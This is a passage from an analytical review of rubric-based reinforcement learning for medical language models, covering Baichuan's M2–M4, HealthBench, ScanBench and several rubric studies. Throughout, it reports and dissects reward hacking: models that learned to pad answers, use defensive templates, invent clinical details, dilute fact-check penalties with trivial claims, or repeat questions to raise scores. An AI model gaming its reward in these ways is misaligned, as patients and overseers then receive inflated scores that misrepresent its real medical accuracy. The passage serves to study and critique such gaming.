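In the last stage, M2 talks to the simulated patient. After each exchange, the system takes a segment of the conversation, and the rubric generator writes criteria for that point in the consultation. M2 then writes the next reply, which the grader scores. Early on, the rubric might reward a question about when the pain began, and later it might reward a diagnosis.

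Grading each reply separately gives the model frequent feedback and keeps early simulator errors from spoiling a whole session. It also means M2 never receives a reward for how a consultation turns out, so a question that seems clever when asked earns points even if the answer is no help. Baichuan lists training on complete sessions as future work and says it has yet to measure and improve the model's skill at questioning patients.

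HealthBench can't fill this gap because it also scores only a single reply. It can show whether M2 asks a sensible next question, but not whether M2 would reach the right diagnosis after ten questions.

### HealthBench results

Baichuan gives these scores for M2 and other open models:

| Model | Hard | Full benchmark | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 34.7 | 60.1 | 91.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.0 | 57.6 | 90.0 |
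| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 25.9 | 55.2 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 22.6 | 53.6 | 91.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 18.7 | 47.8 | 85.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 10.7 | 43.0 | 90.9 |

Most of these rivals are many times larger than M2. Among closed models, Baichuan reports that M2 beat o3, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 on both the full benchmark and Hard. M2 scored 60.1 on the full benchmark, barely above the 59.8 that OpenAI published for o3. GPT-5 was well ahead on Hard, with 46.2. These results date from September 2025, and Baichuan's later models have scored higher. According to 杨 (2026), in *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4*, the company claimed 68.6 on the full benchmark for its M4 model in June 2026.

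Baichuan does not name the model that graded M2's answers. The Ant Group team also used 46.2 as GPT-5's score, so both groups probably copied it from OpenAI. If Baichuan's grader was different from OpenAI's, some of these comparisons could be off by several points.

M2 leads Kimi-K2 by 17 points on the full benchmark and by 24 on Hard, but by only 0.6 on Consensus, where M2 ties with DeepSeek-R1. The scores fit two explanations. Consensus may be too easy to separate strong models, or M2 may have gained mainly on criteria that one physician thought of for one conversation, and little on the basic behaviours that several physicians agreed were needed.

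M2's results by category resemble those of the smaller studies. Baichuan highlights first places in emergency referrals (74.6), completeness (67.2), global health (57.1), context seeking (55.8) and context awareness (48.0). It also lists communication (68.6), but doesn't make clear whether this is HealthBench's measure of communication quality or its theme of speaking to experts and laypeople differently. Accuracy, which accounts for a third of HealthBench's criteria, is missing, but Baichuan gives the list only as examples, so M2 may have done well on accuracy too. Still, Wang and colleagues' model also gained most on completeness and context awareness.

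The main strength of M2's result is that its training rubrics came from Baichuan's generator. The Ant Group team's Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size, trained on HealthBench's own criteria and scored 50.0 on HealthBench Hard, 15 points more than M2. The projects differ in too many other ways, including the starting model and the bonus for short answers, for this gap to measure the effect of the rubrics alone. But one would expect a gap in this direction if part of the score comes from knowing what HealthBench's physicians tend to ask for, which M2 had less opportunity to learn.

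### One answer in detail

Baichuan shows one question from HealthBench Hard with answers from M2 and gpt-oss-120b. In it, a trainee obstetrician asks whether to raise a patient's insulin from 16 to 20 units. The patient is 32 weeks pregnant with gestational diabetes, and her fasting glucose is about 105 mg/dl, above the target of 95.

M2's answer is to increase the dose to 18 units, since going to 20 would be a 25% increase, and to check again after two or three days. gpt-oss-120b's answer is that 18 to 20 units is reasonable, with another check in three or four days. Baichuan judges M2's answer safer and criticises gpt-oss-120b for failing to consider risks such as hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). But the printed gpt-oss-120b answer does cover hypoglycaemia. It opens with advice to the trainee to watch closely for it, then explains why larger increases make it more likely at night and when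 to lower the dose again.

M2's reply also contains the kind of padding that the length bonus was supposed to curb. Besides the dose, it covers screening for preeclampsia and a meeting with the anaesthetist to plan the delivery. Neither helps to decide between 18 units and 20, though both could earn points on a generous rubric.

### The review of 57 hospital cases

Baichuan also asked medical experts to compare M2 with gpt-oss-120b on 57 difficult cases that specialists from several departments had met to discuss at leading Chinese hospitals. The descriptions average 3,000 Chinese characters, and the cases have no agreed right answer. The experts used ten weighted measures, such as medical correctness, completeness and awareness of risk, with the most weight on accuracy and safety.

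| Dimension | Evaluations in which experts preferred M2 |
|---|---|
| Communication | 67% |
| Examination | 45% |
| Diagnosis | 43% |
| Treatment | 37% |
| Safety | 34% |

The experts judged M2 the safer model in only 34% of evaluations. Baichuan reports that M2 was ahead on all five dimensions, so gpt-oss-120b must have won fewer than 34% of the safety evaluations, and more than 32% must have been ties. M2's lead on safety could therefore be very small. Its clear win was in communication, where the experts found its answers easier to read, better organised and more concise. That is encouraging, because rubric training made answers longer and harder to read in the Ant Group experiment.

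The number of independent judgements is uncertain. No whole number of cases out of 57 comes to 34% (19 would be 33% and 20 would be 35%), so each case seems to have produced several evaluations. Baichuan does not say how many experts took part, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which model had written which answer. Even with the names hidden, an expert could learn to tell the models apart after a few cases if their formatting differed as it does in the diabetes example, where gpt-oss-120b fills its answer with tables and M2 writes numbered lists.

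Even a fully blind review could not have isolated the effect of rubric training, because it would have compared models from two companies that differ in many other ways. Baichuan attributes part of M2's advantage to following Chinese clinical guidelines more closely. This is useful to a hospital in China, but M2 could have learned to follow them from its mid-training texts, which included guidelines, rather than from rubric training.

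### General ability

Medical training can damage a model's other skills, so Baichuan also ran seven general tests, with Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode for comparison.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen3-32B | Baichuan-M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Mathematics | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| AIME25 | Mathematics | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| CF-Bench | Following instructions | 75.7 | 77.6 |
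| Arena-Hard-V2.0 | General requests | 44.5 | 45.8 |
| AlignBench | General requests in Chinese | 8.72 | 8.77 |
| WritingBench | Writing | 7.90 | 8.56 |

M2 matches or beats Qwen3-32B on every test, usually by a small margin. The largest gain is on WritingBench, where a language model scores each text against criteria generated for that task. M2's training also rewarded responses scored against rubrics, but on medical tasks.

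By these scores, M2 is a capable general model, but it was not built from Qwen3-32B. Baichuan started from the older Qwen2.5-32B-Base after finding that training from Qwen3-32B was less stable. The differences in the table therefore reflect different starting models, 2 million fine-tuning examples with reasoning largely from DeepSeek-R1, and three kinds of reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of rubrics, Baichuan would have to run the same tests on M2 as it stood after the rule-based stage, just before rubric training. Baichuan had that version but has published no scores for it.

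## What did Baichuan-M3 change after its makers found reward hacking?

*Baichuan-M3*, the February 2026 report on M2's successor, calls Baichuan's earlier rubric method "highly susceptible" to reward hacking. Baichuan had used that method to train M2 and had published it five months earlier. The model had learned to earn points by being wordy, using defensive templates and inventing details.

Baichuan attributes the reward hacking to the way it wrote the rubrics. The rubric generator saw only the question, so the criteria never changed in response to the model's behavior, and the model could learn what they usually rewarded. This explains the padding and the templates better than the invented details, because even an unpredictable rubric will reward a false dose if the grader can't check doses. Baichuan also explains the invented details by noting that once the model meets the common criteria,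 the remaining points come from adding rarer clinical details, which are more likely to be wrong.

The company does not say how often any of this happened, so its account does not show how much of M2's score came from reward hacking.

### Criteria drawn from the model's own answers

M3's training keeps a core set of criteria based on the question alone. To these it adds a dynamic set, which also takes account of the model's earlier answers. Baichuan produces the dynamic criteria in four steps:

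1. The system collects answers that score highly under the current rubric but have hidden faults.
2. A language model looks for the pattern behind the faults and drafts criteria against it.
3. Human experts check that each draft draws a clear line between met and not met, and that it respects principles such as the priority of safety.
4. A criterion that passes enters the rubric only if the model's answers violate it often. It leaves once violations have stayed near zero over several passes through the training data.

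As an invented example, suppose the model starts every answer about a symptom with a list of ten possible emergencies. For the man with the tight chest, that list could earn the 10 points for urging emergency care. A dynamic criterion might then deduct 5 points for naming emergencies that do not fit the symptoms, and be removed once the model stops writing such lists.

Retiring a criterion has little effect at first if every answer in a group already avoids the fault it penalizes, because the criterion then cannot separate one answer from another. But the fault would still raise scores on the core criteria, so it could return once the penalty is gone. The system would then have to detect the fault again before it could restore the criterion.

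The first step is the hardest to assess. Collecting high-scoring answers with hidden faults requires finding faults that the grader missed, and Baichuan does not explain who or what finds them. It also does not report how many dynamic criteria or experts there were. Most importantly, no experiment compares dynamic rubrics with static ones, even though, of all M3's changes, dynamic rubrics most directly address the cause that Baichuan identified.

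### A fact checker

To address invented details, Baichuan added a fact checker that runs alongside the rubric grader. One model splits each answer into single-fact claims that make sense on their own. A second model searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources until it has enough evidence, then labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

GPT-5 was too slow to extract claims during training, so Baichuan taught an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. This raised the number of claims the small model finds per answer from 8.5 to about 47. It recovers 73% of the claims that GPT-5 finds, so the other 27% are not checked during training.

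Searching for every claim would also take too long. Different answers to one question tend to make the same claims in different words, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for identical or similar claims. The share of claims that already had a stored verdict rose from under 40% early in training to around 80%.

Claims with similar wording can still differ in important ways. Baichuan acknowledges that claims with slightly different doses may share a verdict, and it relies on the next step, which turns the verdicts into a penalty, to limit the effect of such errors. But that step also groups claims by similarity, so it is hard to see how it would distinguish 15 mg from 20 mg.

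### A penalty that depends on the rubric score

The simplest penalty is the share of an answer's claims that are false. Baichuan points out that a model can game this penalty by adding true but trivial statements, which lower the share without correcting anything, or by writing short, cautious answers that leave little to check.

To counter padding, M3's training groups claims that mean nearly the same thing and counts each group once. It then weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, which Baichuan says concentrates the penalty on core errors. That seems doubtful, because every claim comes from a sentence in the answer, and a trivial claim should resemble its source about as closely as the diagnosis resembles its own. Adding new trivial facts, rather than paraphrases, can still dilute the penalty. If 4 of 40 equally weighted claims are bad, their share is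 10%, and adding 40 true claims with the same weight cuts that to 5%.

Against timid answers, Baichuan phases the penalty in as the rubric reward rises:

Total reward = T − g × F

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (T − 0.85)))

Here T is the rubric reward, calculated with the two-sided formula, and F is the weighted share of claims labelled refuted or uncertain. The fraction of the penalty that applies, g, is under 1% when T is 0.75 and over 99% when T is 0.95.

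Take an answer with 40 equally weighted claims, of which either four or eight are bad.

| Rubric reward | Fraction of penalty applied | Total with 4 bad claims | Total with 8 bad claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.7% | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 7.6% | 0.792 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 92.4% | 0.808 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 99.3% | 0.851 | 0.751 |

With four bad claims, raising the rubric reward from 0.80 to 0.90 adds only 0.015 to the total. With eight, it lowers the total from 0.785 to 0.715, so training would favour the answer that meets fewer criteria, though both answers have the same share of errors. This can happen whenever F is above 8%, because near a rubric reward of 0.85 the penalty then grows faster than the reward.

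The gate depends on the score of each answer, not on how far training has progressed, although Baichuan describes it as a curriculum in which the model learns to reason before it faces strict factual limits. If the model never reaches 0.75 on a difficult question, the gate barely penalizes its errors there, even at the end of training. Answer A in the chest-pain example scored 0.67, so it would lose only about 0.0001 if its advice to seek emergency care were surrounded by false statements.

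### What fact checking did to the scores

To measure the effect, Baichuan built HealthBench-Hallu, which checks the claims a model makes in its answers to HealthBench questions. The hallucination rate is the number of refuted claims plus half the number of uncertain claims, divided by the total number of claims. The last column below shows this rate, calculated from the company's figures.

| Model | HealthBench | Refuted | Uncertain | Hallucination rate |
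|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| M3 without the factuality penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

Without the penalty, M3's rate of refuted claims is nearly twice as high, yet the model scores 1.1 points higher on HealthBench. The physicians' criteria evidently do not catch many of these errors. A model can therefore score higher on HealthBench while being much less accurate, at least as Baichuan's fact checker measures it.

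An appendix compares three training runs that started from the same earlier version of the model. With the rubric reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 0.08. A fixed penalty reduced the hallucination rate but also sharply lowered the HealthBench score. With M3's gated penalty, the hallucination rate ended at about 0.035 and the HealthBench score at about 0.665.

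These runs are good evidence that the factuality reward as a whole had an effect that the rubric reward did not, but they don't show which part of it was responsible, because the run with the fixed penalty lacked both the gate and the new way of counting claims.

HealthBench-Hallu is also not fully independent of the training. It uses the same fact-checking procedure, except that GPT-5 extracts the claims and each claim gets a fresh search instead of a stored verdict. It can therefore expose errors that the small extractor missed or a stored verdict hid, but it probably shares any bias in how the checker finds and interprets evidence. The number of claims also matters, but Baichuan does not report it for each model. If M3 learned to make safer, less specific statements, its hallucination rate would fall without any improvement in its medical knowledge.

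Baichuan reports that M3 had the lowest hallucination rate of the models it tested. M3 beat GPT-5.2 only because it had fewer uncertain claims; a slightly larger share of its claims were refuted than of GPT-5.2's.

Baichuan also probed M3's apparent internal knowledge and compared it with the model's written claims. After the factuality training, 44.9% of M3's refuted claims matched that knowledge, a higher share than before. Baichuan concludes that the training mainly stops M3 from contradicting its internal knowledge, which is plausible. Its other conclusion, that most remaining errors are "honest" ones, goes too far, because fewer than half of the refuted claims matched that knowledge.

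### The HealthBench Hard score

M3 scores 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 42.0 and nearly 10 points above M2. The better rubrics may not account for all of the gain over M2, because M3 also has 235 billion parameters, over seven times as many as M2, and Baichuan trained it differently.

The company first trained separate expert models in questioning patients, giving health advice, and general reasoning, instead of training one model on everything. It then combined their skills through distillation, in which a student model learns from the experts' outputs. Finally, the student wrote its own answers and learned from both the rewards and the experts' guidance.

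The method of combining the experts affects the score by itself. The standard method keeps training the student to assign higher probability to the expert's words. Baichuan's version stops raising a word's probability once the student assigns it at least as much as the expert does. With the same data and starting model, this change raised the Hard score from 33.2 to 38.5 and left the consultation score almost unchanged. The 5.3-point gain, which did not depend on how the rubrics were written, is more than half the difference between M2 and M3.

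M3 improved most over M2 in the HealthBench categories of context seeking and context awareness. Baichuan attributes this to its new consultation training, which rewards asking for missing facts. The explanation is reasonable, but Baichuan did not test it by training M3 without the consultation training and running HealthBench again.

### Penalties for repeated questions

Baichuan rewarded M2 for single replies, not for the outcome of a consultation. For M3, it divided the consultation into questioning, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, and making a final diagnosis, and rewarded each stage separately. Work from one stage passes to the next only if it meets a quality threshold, so that the model does not learn to reason from poor earlier work.

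Rewarding a whole conversation makes a different kind of reward hacking possible. If the score depends on how much relevant information the model collects, the model can raise it by asking more questions, including ones the patient has already answered.

Baichuan's remedy is SPAR, short for Step-Penalized Advantage with Relative baseline. A grader scores the full conversation against a rubric, and a second checker looks for faults in each exchange. A faulty exchange receives only a fraction of the overall reward, perhaps 0.1 for repetition and 0.9 for stiff phrasing. If an exchange has several faults, only the worst counts. SPAR then subtracts the average unreduced reward from the reduced reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation as GRPO does.

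Suppose a conversation scores 0.80 in a group with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its good exchanges get an advantage of +1. An exchange that repeats a question has its score reduced to 0.08, so its advantage is (0.08 − 0.70) / 0.10 = −6.2. A stiffly worded exchange gets +0.2. Training therefore discourages the repeated question without penalizing the useful exchanges around it.

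An ablation isolates the effect of SPAR better than any experiment isolates that of the new rubrics. Training on the overall reward alone steadily raised the rubric score but also made the model repeat itself more. Deducting points from the whole conversation for repetition fixed this but made the questioning much less logical. SPAR reduced repetition and kept the questioning logical. GPT-5 rated both qualities on a three-point scale, so the result does not depend on the rubric score alone. However, the result covers only repetition and the order of questions, so it does not show that patients would get better diagnoses.

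Baichuan also changed the simulated patient. It found that patients who volunteered information or took the lead made M2's simulator unstable, so M3's patients mostly wait for questions. In a quarter of the training conversations, the model takes over partway through, after an interruption such as an anxious question about treatment. Passive patients make training more stable, but they give a large advantage to a doctor who asks about everything.

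### ScanBench

Baichuan's main test of these skills is ScanBench, which it modelled on the OSCE, a practical exam in which medical students move between stations and interview actors playing patients. ScanBench has 303 cases from 12 departments, including 111 from general practice.

At the first station, the model questions a simulated patient, and GPT-4.1 checks its questions against a list of points it should cover. The lists contain 8,857 items, or about 29 per case, and Baichuan marks just over half as critical. At the second station, the model chooses from 38 categories of tests, and essential tests count most. At the third, it gives a diagnosis, which earns credit according to its position in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases.

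M3 scored 74.9 on questioning, 72.1 on tests and 74.4 on diagnosis. GPT-5.2 came second on questioning, 12.4 points behind. The physician baseline was over 20 points below M3, although the physicians worked at top-grade Chinese hospitals and had at least five years' experience. etnet's *【ＡＩ】百川智能發布新一代開源醫療模型，預計明年啟動IPO* (2026) reports that, at the model's launch on 13 January 2026, the company claimed M3 had outperformed human doctors in every part of the test.

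The physicians' scores are a reason for some caution about what the checklist measures. On identifying urgent risks, they scored 40.1 and M3 scored 75.8. Experienced doctors may miss most of the danger signs, and they may also lose a point each time they skip a question whose answer would not change what they do next. Baichuan does not say how many physicians took part. M3's lead on diagnosis is more persuasive because that score depends on reaching the right disease, though the evidence for each diagnosis still comes from the earlier questioning.

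ScanBench resembles M3's training in several ways. Baichuan designed both, and the benchmark's three stations follow the order of the training stages. During training, M3 also questioned simulated patients and earned rewards for collecting items listed in a rubric. Even if all 303 cases were new to M3, the scoring criteria came from the same source as those used in its training. Neither GPT-5.2 nor the doctors had comparable practice at covering these lists.

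Baichuan took the useful precaution of excluding easy items that come up in every consultation, such as the patient's age and sex, so the model cannot earn those points with a standard opening. Publishing the benchmark would let others check the rest. According to the M3 model card on Ollama, a site for downloading open models, the benchmark would be released "soon".

### M3 Plus and M4

Nine days after M3, Baichuan launched M3 Plus and reported a hallucination rate of 2.6%, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】百川智能時隔9天升級發布M3 Plus新模型，API調用降價70%* (2026). Its next major model, M4, followed in June with a rate of 3.3%. If the company used the same test, that is slightly better than M3 but worse than M3 Plus. In the same comparison as M4, 杨 gives 3.8% for GPT-5.5 and 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.7.

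*Baichuan-M4* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised method, SPAR++, which attaches rewards to important passages in a conversation. SPAR++ also rewards the model for finishing a consultation in fewer turns, but only if the medical quality is high enough. This condition, which resembles the one on M2's bonus for short answers, is meant to stop the model from skipping the patient's history.

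M4 leads GPT-5.5 by 15.9 points on HealthBench Hard. On ScanBench, 杨 reports scores of 79.0 for first visits and 74.7 for a new set of follow-up visits, and says more than 150 doctors helped build the benchmark. But M4 can also search medical literature and keep long-term patient records, and Baichuan doesn't discuss dynamic rubrics in its account of M4. It also publishes no experiment that removes any one part of its training, so the effect of dynamic rubrics remains unmeasured.

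## Do rubrics checked by physicians or shared across cases transfer better?

Three research teams have compared rubrics from different sources on the same training questions, which Baichuan never did. When physicians edited machine-written rubrics, scores rose modestly on most tests. Criteria shared across cases worked about as well as rubrics written for each case. Training on criteria that three language models agreed on, with no physician involved, led to higher scores on HealthBench Hard than training on any single model's criteria. But the one team that ran a range of medical exams found that exam scores barely changed.

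### What physicians added to machine drafts

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, ran the clearest test of physician checking. They started from public collections in which people had compared two models' answers to the same question, such as Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers. GPT-5.1 picked out 7,034 medical questions, and the team made a rubric for each:

1. Three physicians independently chose the better of the two answers. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, and the majority decided the rest.
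2. GPT-5.1 read the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria.
3. One physician flagged errors, vague wording and omissions in the draft. A second physician audited the changes, and the two repeated the process until both accepted the rubric. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round.

Even the drafts drew on physicians' judgement, because GPT-5.1 was given the answer they preferred. Those preferences were useful because physicians agreed with the original users' votes only 60% to 64% of the time. Comparing drafts with finished rubrics therefore measures the value of physicians' editing and understates their overall contribution.

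The editing was also quick. The 111 physicians spent 632 hours in total, or 5.4 minutes per question, and the work cost about $15,000. Two physicians reviewed each rubric, in an average of 1.34 rounds, so a single review took about two minutes at most.

Lyu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the different rubrics with GRPO. Qwen3-32B graded responses during training, and GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench. The two graders agreed on 87.6% of verdicts in a sample of 11,446, so GPT-4.1's verdicts were usually similar to those of the training grader, even though it was a separate model.

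The team used two benchmarks besides HealthBench. LLMEval-Med is a medical benchmark with expert-written checklists. Arena-Hard-v2 covers general requests, and a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed baseline model, without a medical rubric. The last two columns show results for rubrics built from shared principles, which the next part explains.

| Test | Before training | Drafts | Edited by physicians | Principles, same questions | Principles, more questions |
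|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| HealthBench, full | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 44.7 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 87.2 |
| LLMEval-Med, language understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 52.6 | 55.4 |
| Arena-Hard-v2, hard prompts | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
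| Arena-Hard-v2, creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 51.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the draft rubrics raised the HealthBench Hard score by 16.0 points, and physicians' editing added another 1.7. Editing mattered more on the full benchmark, where it added 4.1 of the 10.4 points gained. On LLMEval-Med's reasoning questions, training on the drafts left the score unchanged, so the whole gain came from editing.

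Editing improved six of the seven scores, but on safety and ethics the model trained on drafts did 3.6 points better. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless claim that physician supervision made safety-critical behaviour, such as sending urgent cases to care, more consistent. They report one score per test and no error bars, so differences of a few points in either direction could be partly due to chance.

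The rise in the creative writing score from 13.2 to 55.3 is surprising after training on medical questions alone. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model got better at tracking what users want and organising its answers, which seems plausible. The gain can't come from learning HealthBench's criteria. Longer answers may explain part of it, because language-model judges tend to favour them and the team does not report answer length. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, which was also one of the sources of the training questions, so the test is closer to the training than its subject suggests.

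### Criteria shared across cases

Physicians cannot check a rubric for every possible question, so Lyu and colleagues condensed the finished rubrics into 119 principles. They sorted the rubrics by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and type of task. Within each category, GPT-5.1 summarised clusters of similar criteria, and physicians edited the results. One principle is that when only an examination or a test could settle the question, the model should state the limits of remote advice, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a concrete, low-risk way to find out more.

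GPT-5.1 assigns the categories for a new question, retrieves about 23 matching principles and turns them into 7 to 20 specific criteria, which no physician has to review.

On the same 7,034 questions, these rubrics did better than physician-edited ones on both HealthBench measures and worse on the other five. The differences are small, but the headings used to assemble the rubrics may explain the pattern. Urgency, uncertainty and expertise correspond to three of HealthBench's themes: emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty and expertise-tailored communication. A rubric assembled under those headings will tend to reward the same things as HealthBench, even if no HealthBench criterion went into it.

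The main advantage of principles is that they take little work to apply. Lyu and colleagues used them to make rubrics for another 16,872 questions, and the model trained on the larger set had the best score on five of the seven tests. The model trained on physician-edited rubrics still scored higher on reasoning and language understanding, although those rubrics covered fewer than a third as many questions. Training on the larger set also raised the scores of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench Hard and from 34.9 to 79.4 on creative writing.

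It is unclear how many of those questions the models saw. Lyu and colleagues stopped most of their main runs within 20 steps and reported a batch size of 64. If that means 64 questions, each of those runs covered at most 1,280, and the larger collection made the questions more varied but not more numerous. A separate experiment supports the value of variety: with computation held constant, the HealthBench Hard score rose as the team used more distinct questions and fewer passes through each.

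In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) at the health company Optum reduced the shared material further, to a fixed list of 29 criteria. They took the physicians' rubrics for HealthBench's health data tasks, grouped criteria with similar meanings, cleaned up the groups by hand and wrote one general criterion for each. For example, one physician's criterion against invented patient details and another's against invented laboratory results became a single rule against making up clinical information.

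A language model then rates each of the 29 criteria from 1 to 5 for relevance to the prompt and keeps those above a threshold, which leaves 11.5 criteria on average. An answer gains one point for each positive criterion it meets and loses one for each negative criterion it meets. All criteria carry equal weight, so an answer loses no more for a dangerous recommendation than for poor formatting.

Selecting criteria for each prompt is essential. Applying all 29 criteria to every prompt cut Qwen3-8B's score on health data tasks from 0.345 to 0.051. This may be partly because the list includes items such as "The answer should provide a combination therapy", which is bad advice for most patients.

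On health data conversations held back from training, the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Source of the criteria | Score |
|---|---|
| One generic instruction to follow the user's request | 0.278 |
| Existing criteria retrieved by similarity | 0.307 |
| A new rubric by GPT-4.1 for each prompt | 0.321 |
| The 29 shared criteria, selected for each prompt | 0.345 |

Yang and colleagues found that the shared criteria did about as well as the physicians' original rubrics, which is good evidence that condensing the rubrics loses little. The evidence that shared criteria beat machine-written ones is weaker, because the shared criteria had the advantage of coming from the benchmark, and their lead was 2.4 points on part of a set of only 477 conversations.

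The team describes two other tests as out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. One, HealthBench Hard, is more difficult but uses criteria written by the same physicians. It also contains health data tasks, so it would share some conversations with the training set unless the team removed them. CSEDB is a better test. This Chinese benchmark, translated into English for the study, has 2,069 invented clinical cases and its own expert rubrics for safety and effectiveness. The shared criteria gave the best CSEDB results of the rewards compared, for both the 8-billion and the 32-billion model, so at least some of what the models learned from them carries over to rubrics by other authors.

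These gains may not come from the reward alone, because the team also put the selected criteria in the model's prompt during training. Prompting alone can have a large effect. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the criteria without any training, its score for context awareness on health data tasks rose from 0.225 to 0.497, while its accuracy score rose only from 0.644 to 0.686. The figures were almost the same when o3 did the grading instead of GPT-4.1. GPT-5 learned no medicine from these general instructions. Its score rose because they described what HealthBench's physicians look for. A model can learn the same information from training on rubrics, so a higher HealthBench score alone doesn't show that its medical judgement has improved.

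The shared criteria did have one clear benefit. One of the 29 penalises long and redundant answers. After training on the shared criteria, the model's answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 before training and 425 after training on the physicians' rubrics. In a published example, a user asks for notes on a child's ear infection in the standard format for clinical records. Before training, Qwen3-32B added signs the user had not mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum. After training, it wrote a short note with only the reported facts, an improvement a doctor would want regardless of the benchmark.

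### Agreement between models in place of physicians

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, used no physicians to make their rubrics. They collected 5,166 prompts, 70% of them from RaR-Medicine, the set that Gunjal and colleagues built. Another 20% were medical prompts from a second public collection, RubricHub, and the remaining 10% were RubricHub's general chat and instruction-following prompts. The team then made new rubrics:

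1. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for the prompt, without seeing one another's.
2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro removed criteria with errors or contradictions and grouped those that expressed the same point.
3. A point stayed only if all three models had proposed it.
4. The team kept at most ten such criteria per prompt and added two fixed ones, for factual correctness and for the appropriateness of the answer.

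This filter removes mistakes and quirks specific to one model, but not errors that all three share. It also discards good points that only one or two of the models produced.

Zhu and colleagues made two further changes to how the rubric becomes a training signal. The first is three-state scoring, which gives 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. Ordinary scoring gives zero both to an answer that omits the right dose and to one that states a wrong dose. The second change handles ties. When all eight answers to a prompt get the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal, a judge compares the answers in pairs. A preference counts only if the judge makes the same choice after the order of the two answers is reversed.

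The team added these parts one at a time to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the same prompts and number of passes. Qwen3-32B graded responses during training, and GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench Hard. MedXpertQA and DiagnosisArena are difficult medical exams, PubMedQA has questions about research abstracts, GPQA-Diamond is a graduate-level science exam, and IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

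| Training | HealthBench Hard | MedXpertQA | DiagnosisArena | PubMedQA | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 16.6 | 40.7 | 76.4 | 42.0 | 87.3 |
| Rubrics by GPT-5 Mini alone | 26.0 | 16.4 | 41.0 | 71.6 | 48.3 | 82.3 |
| Consensus rubrics | 32.7 | 15.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 58.1 | 45.3 |
| Consensus and three-state scoring | 36.4 | 15.8 | 47.1 | 71.6 | 55.9 | 44.4 |
| Full method, with tie-breaking | 39.0 | 17.0 | 44.2 | 71.8 | 59.4 | 74.7 |

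The full method gained 32.7 points on HealthBench Hard. Ordinary rubrics written only by GPT-5 Mini, an inexpensive model and the best single author on this test, account for 19.7 of those points, or about 60%. Consensus added 6.7, three-state scoring 3.7 and tie-breaking 2.6. The consensus step also included the review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of agreement from that of the review.

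These runs all used the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the differences between them. It could explain part of the gain they share, because the team did not train without the 10% of general prompts. The method does not include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zhu and colleagues used DPO only in a comparison run, where they added it to GRPO with the same prompts and three-state rewards. That model scored just 17.5 on HealthBench Hard.

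Zhu and colleagues averaged 39.0 over three evaluations. InfiMed-ORBIT, whose rubric generator worked from HealthBench criteria, scored at most 37.3 with a similar 4-billion-parameter model after training on 28,000 consultations. Zhu and colleagues used fewer than a fifth as many prompts and no HealthBench examples, and they found no HealthBench Hard conversations among their prompts. A small model can evidently reach this level without imitating HealthBench's rubrics, although the two projects also differ in other ways.

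Answer length is a reason for caution. Late in training, the full method's answers averaged about 4,500 tokens, and the length penalty began only at 6,144. With consensus rubrics alone, answers had averaged over 5,200 tokens; three-state scoring and tie-breaking both shortened them. Zhu and colleagues suspect reward hacking in the consensus-only version, because ordinary scoring doesn't deduct points for false claims in a padded answer.

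Two medical experts reviewed rubrics for 17 questions without knowing where each rubric had come from. Both judged 99.3% of the criteria from the consensus method clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from single models, which supports the claim that consensus removes irrelevant criteria. The two kinds of rubric did not clearly differ in the share of criteria that were also medically valid, confined to a single point and not redundant. Nobody with medical training judged whether the model gave better answers as a result of the consensus method.

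### Rubrics turned into a reward model

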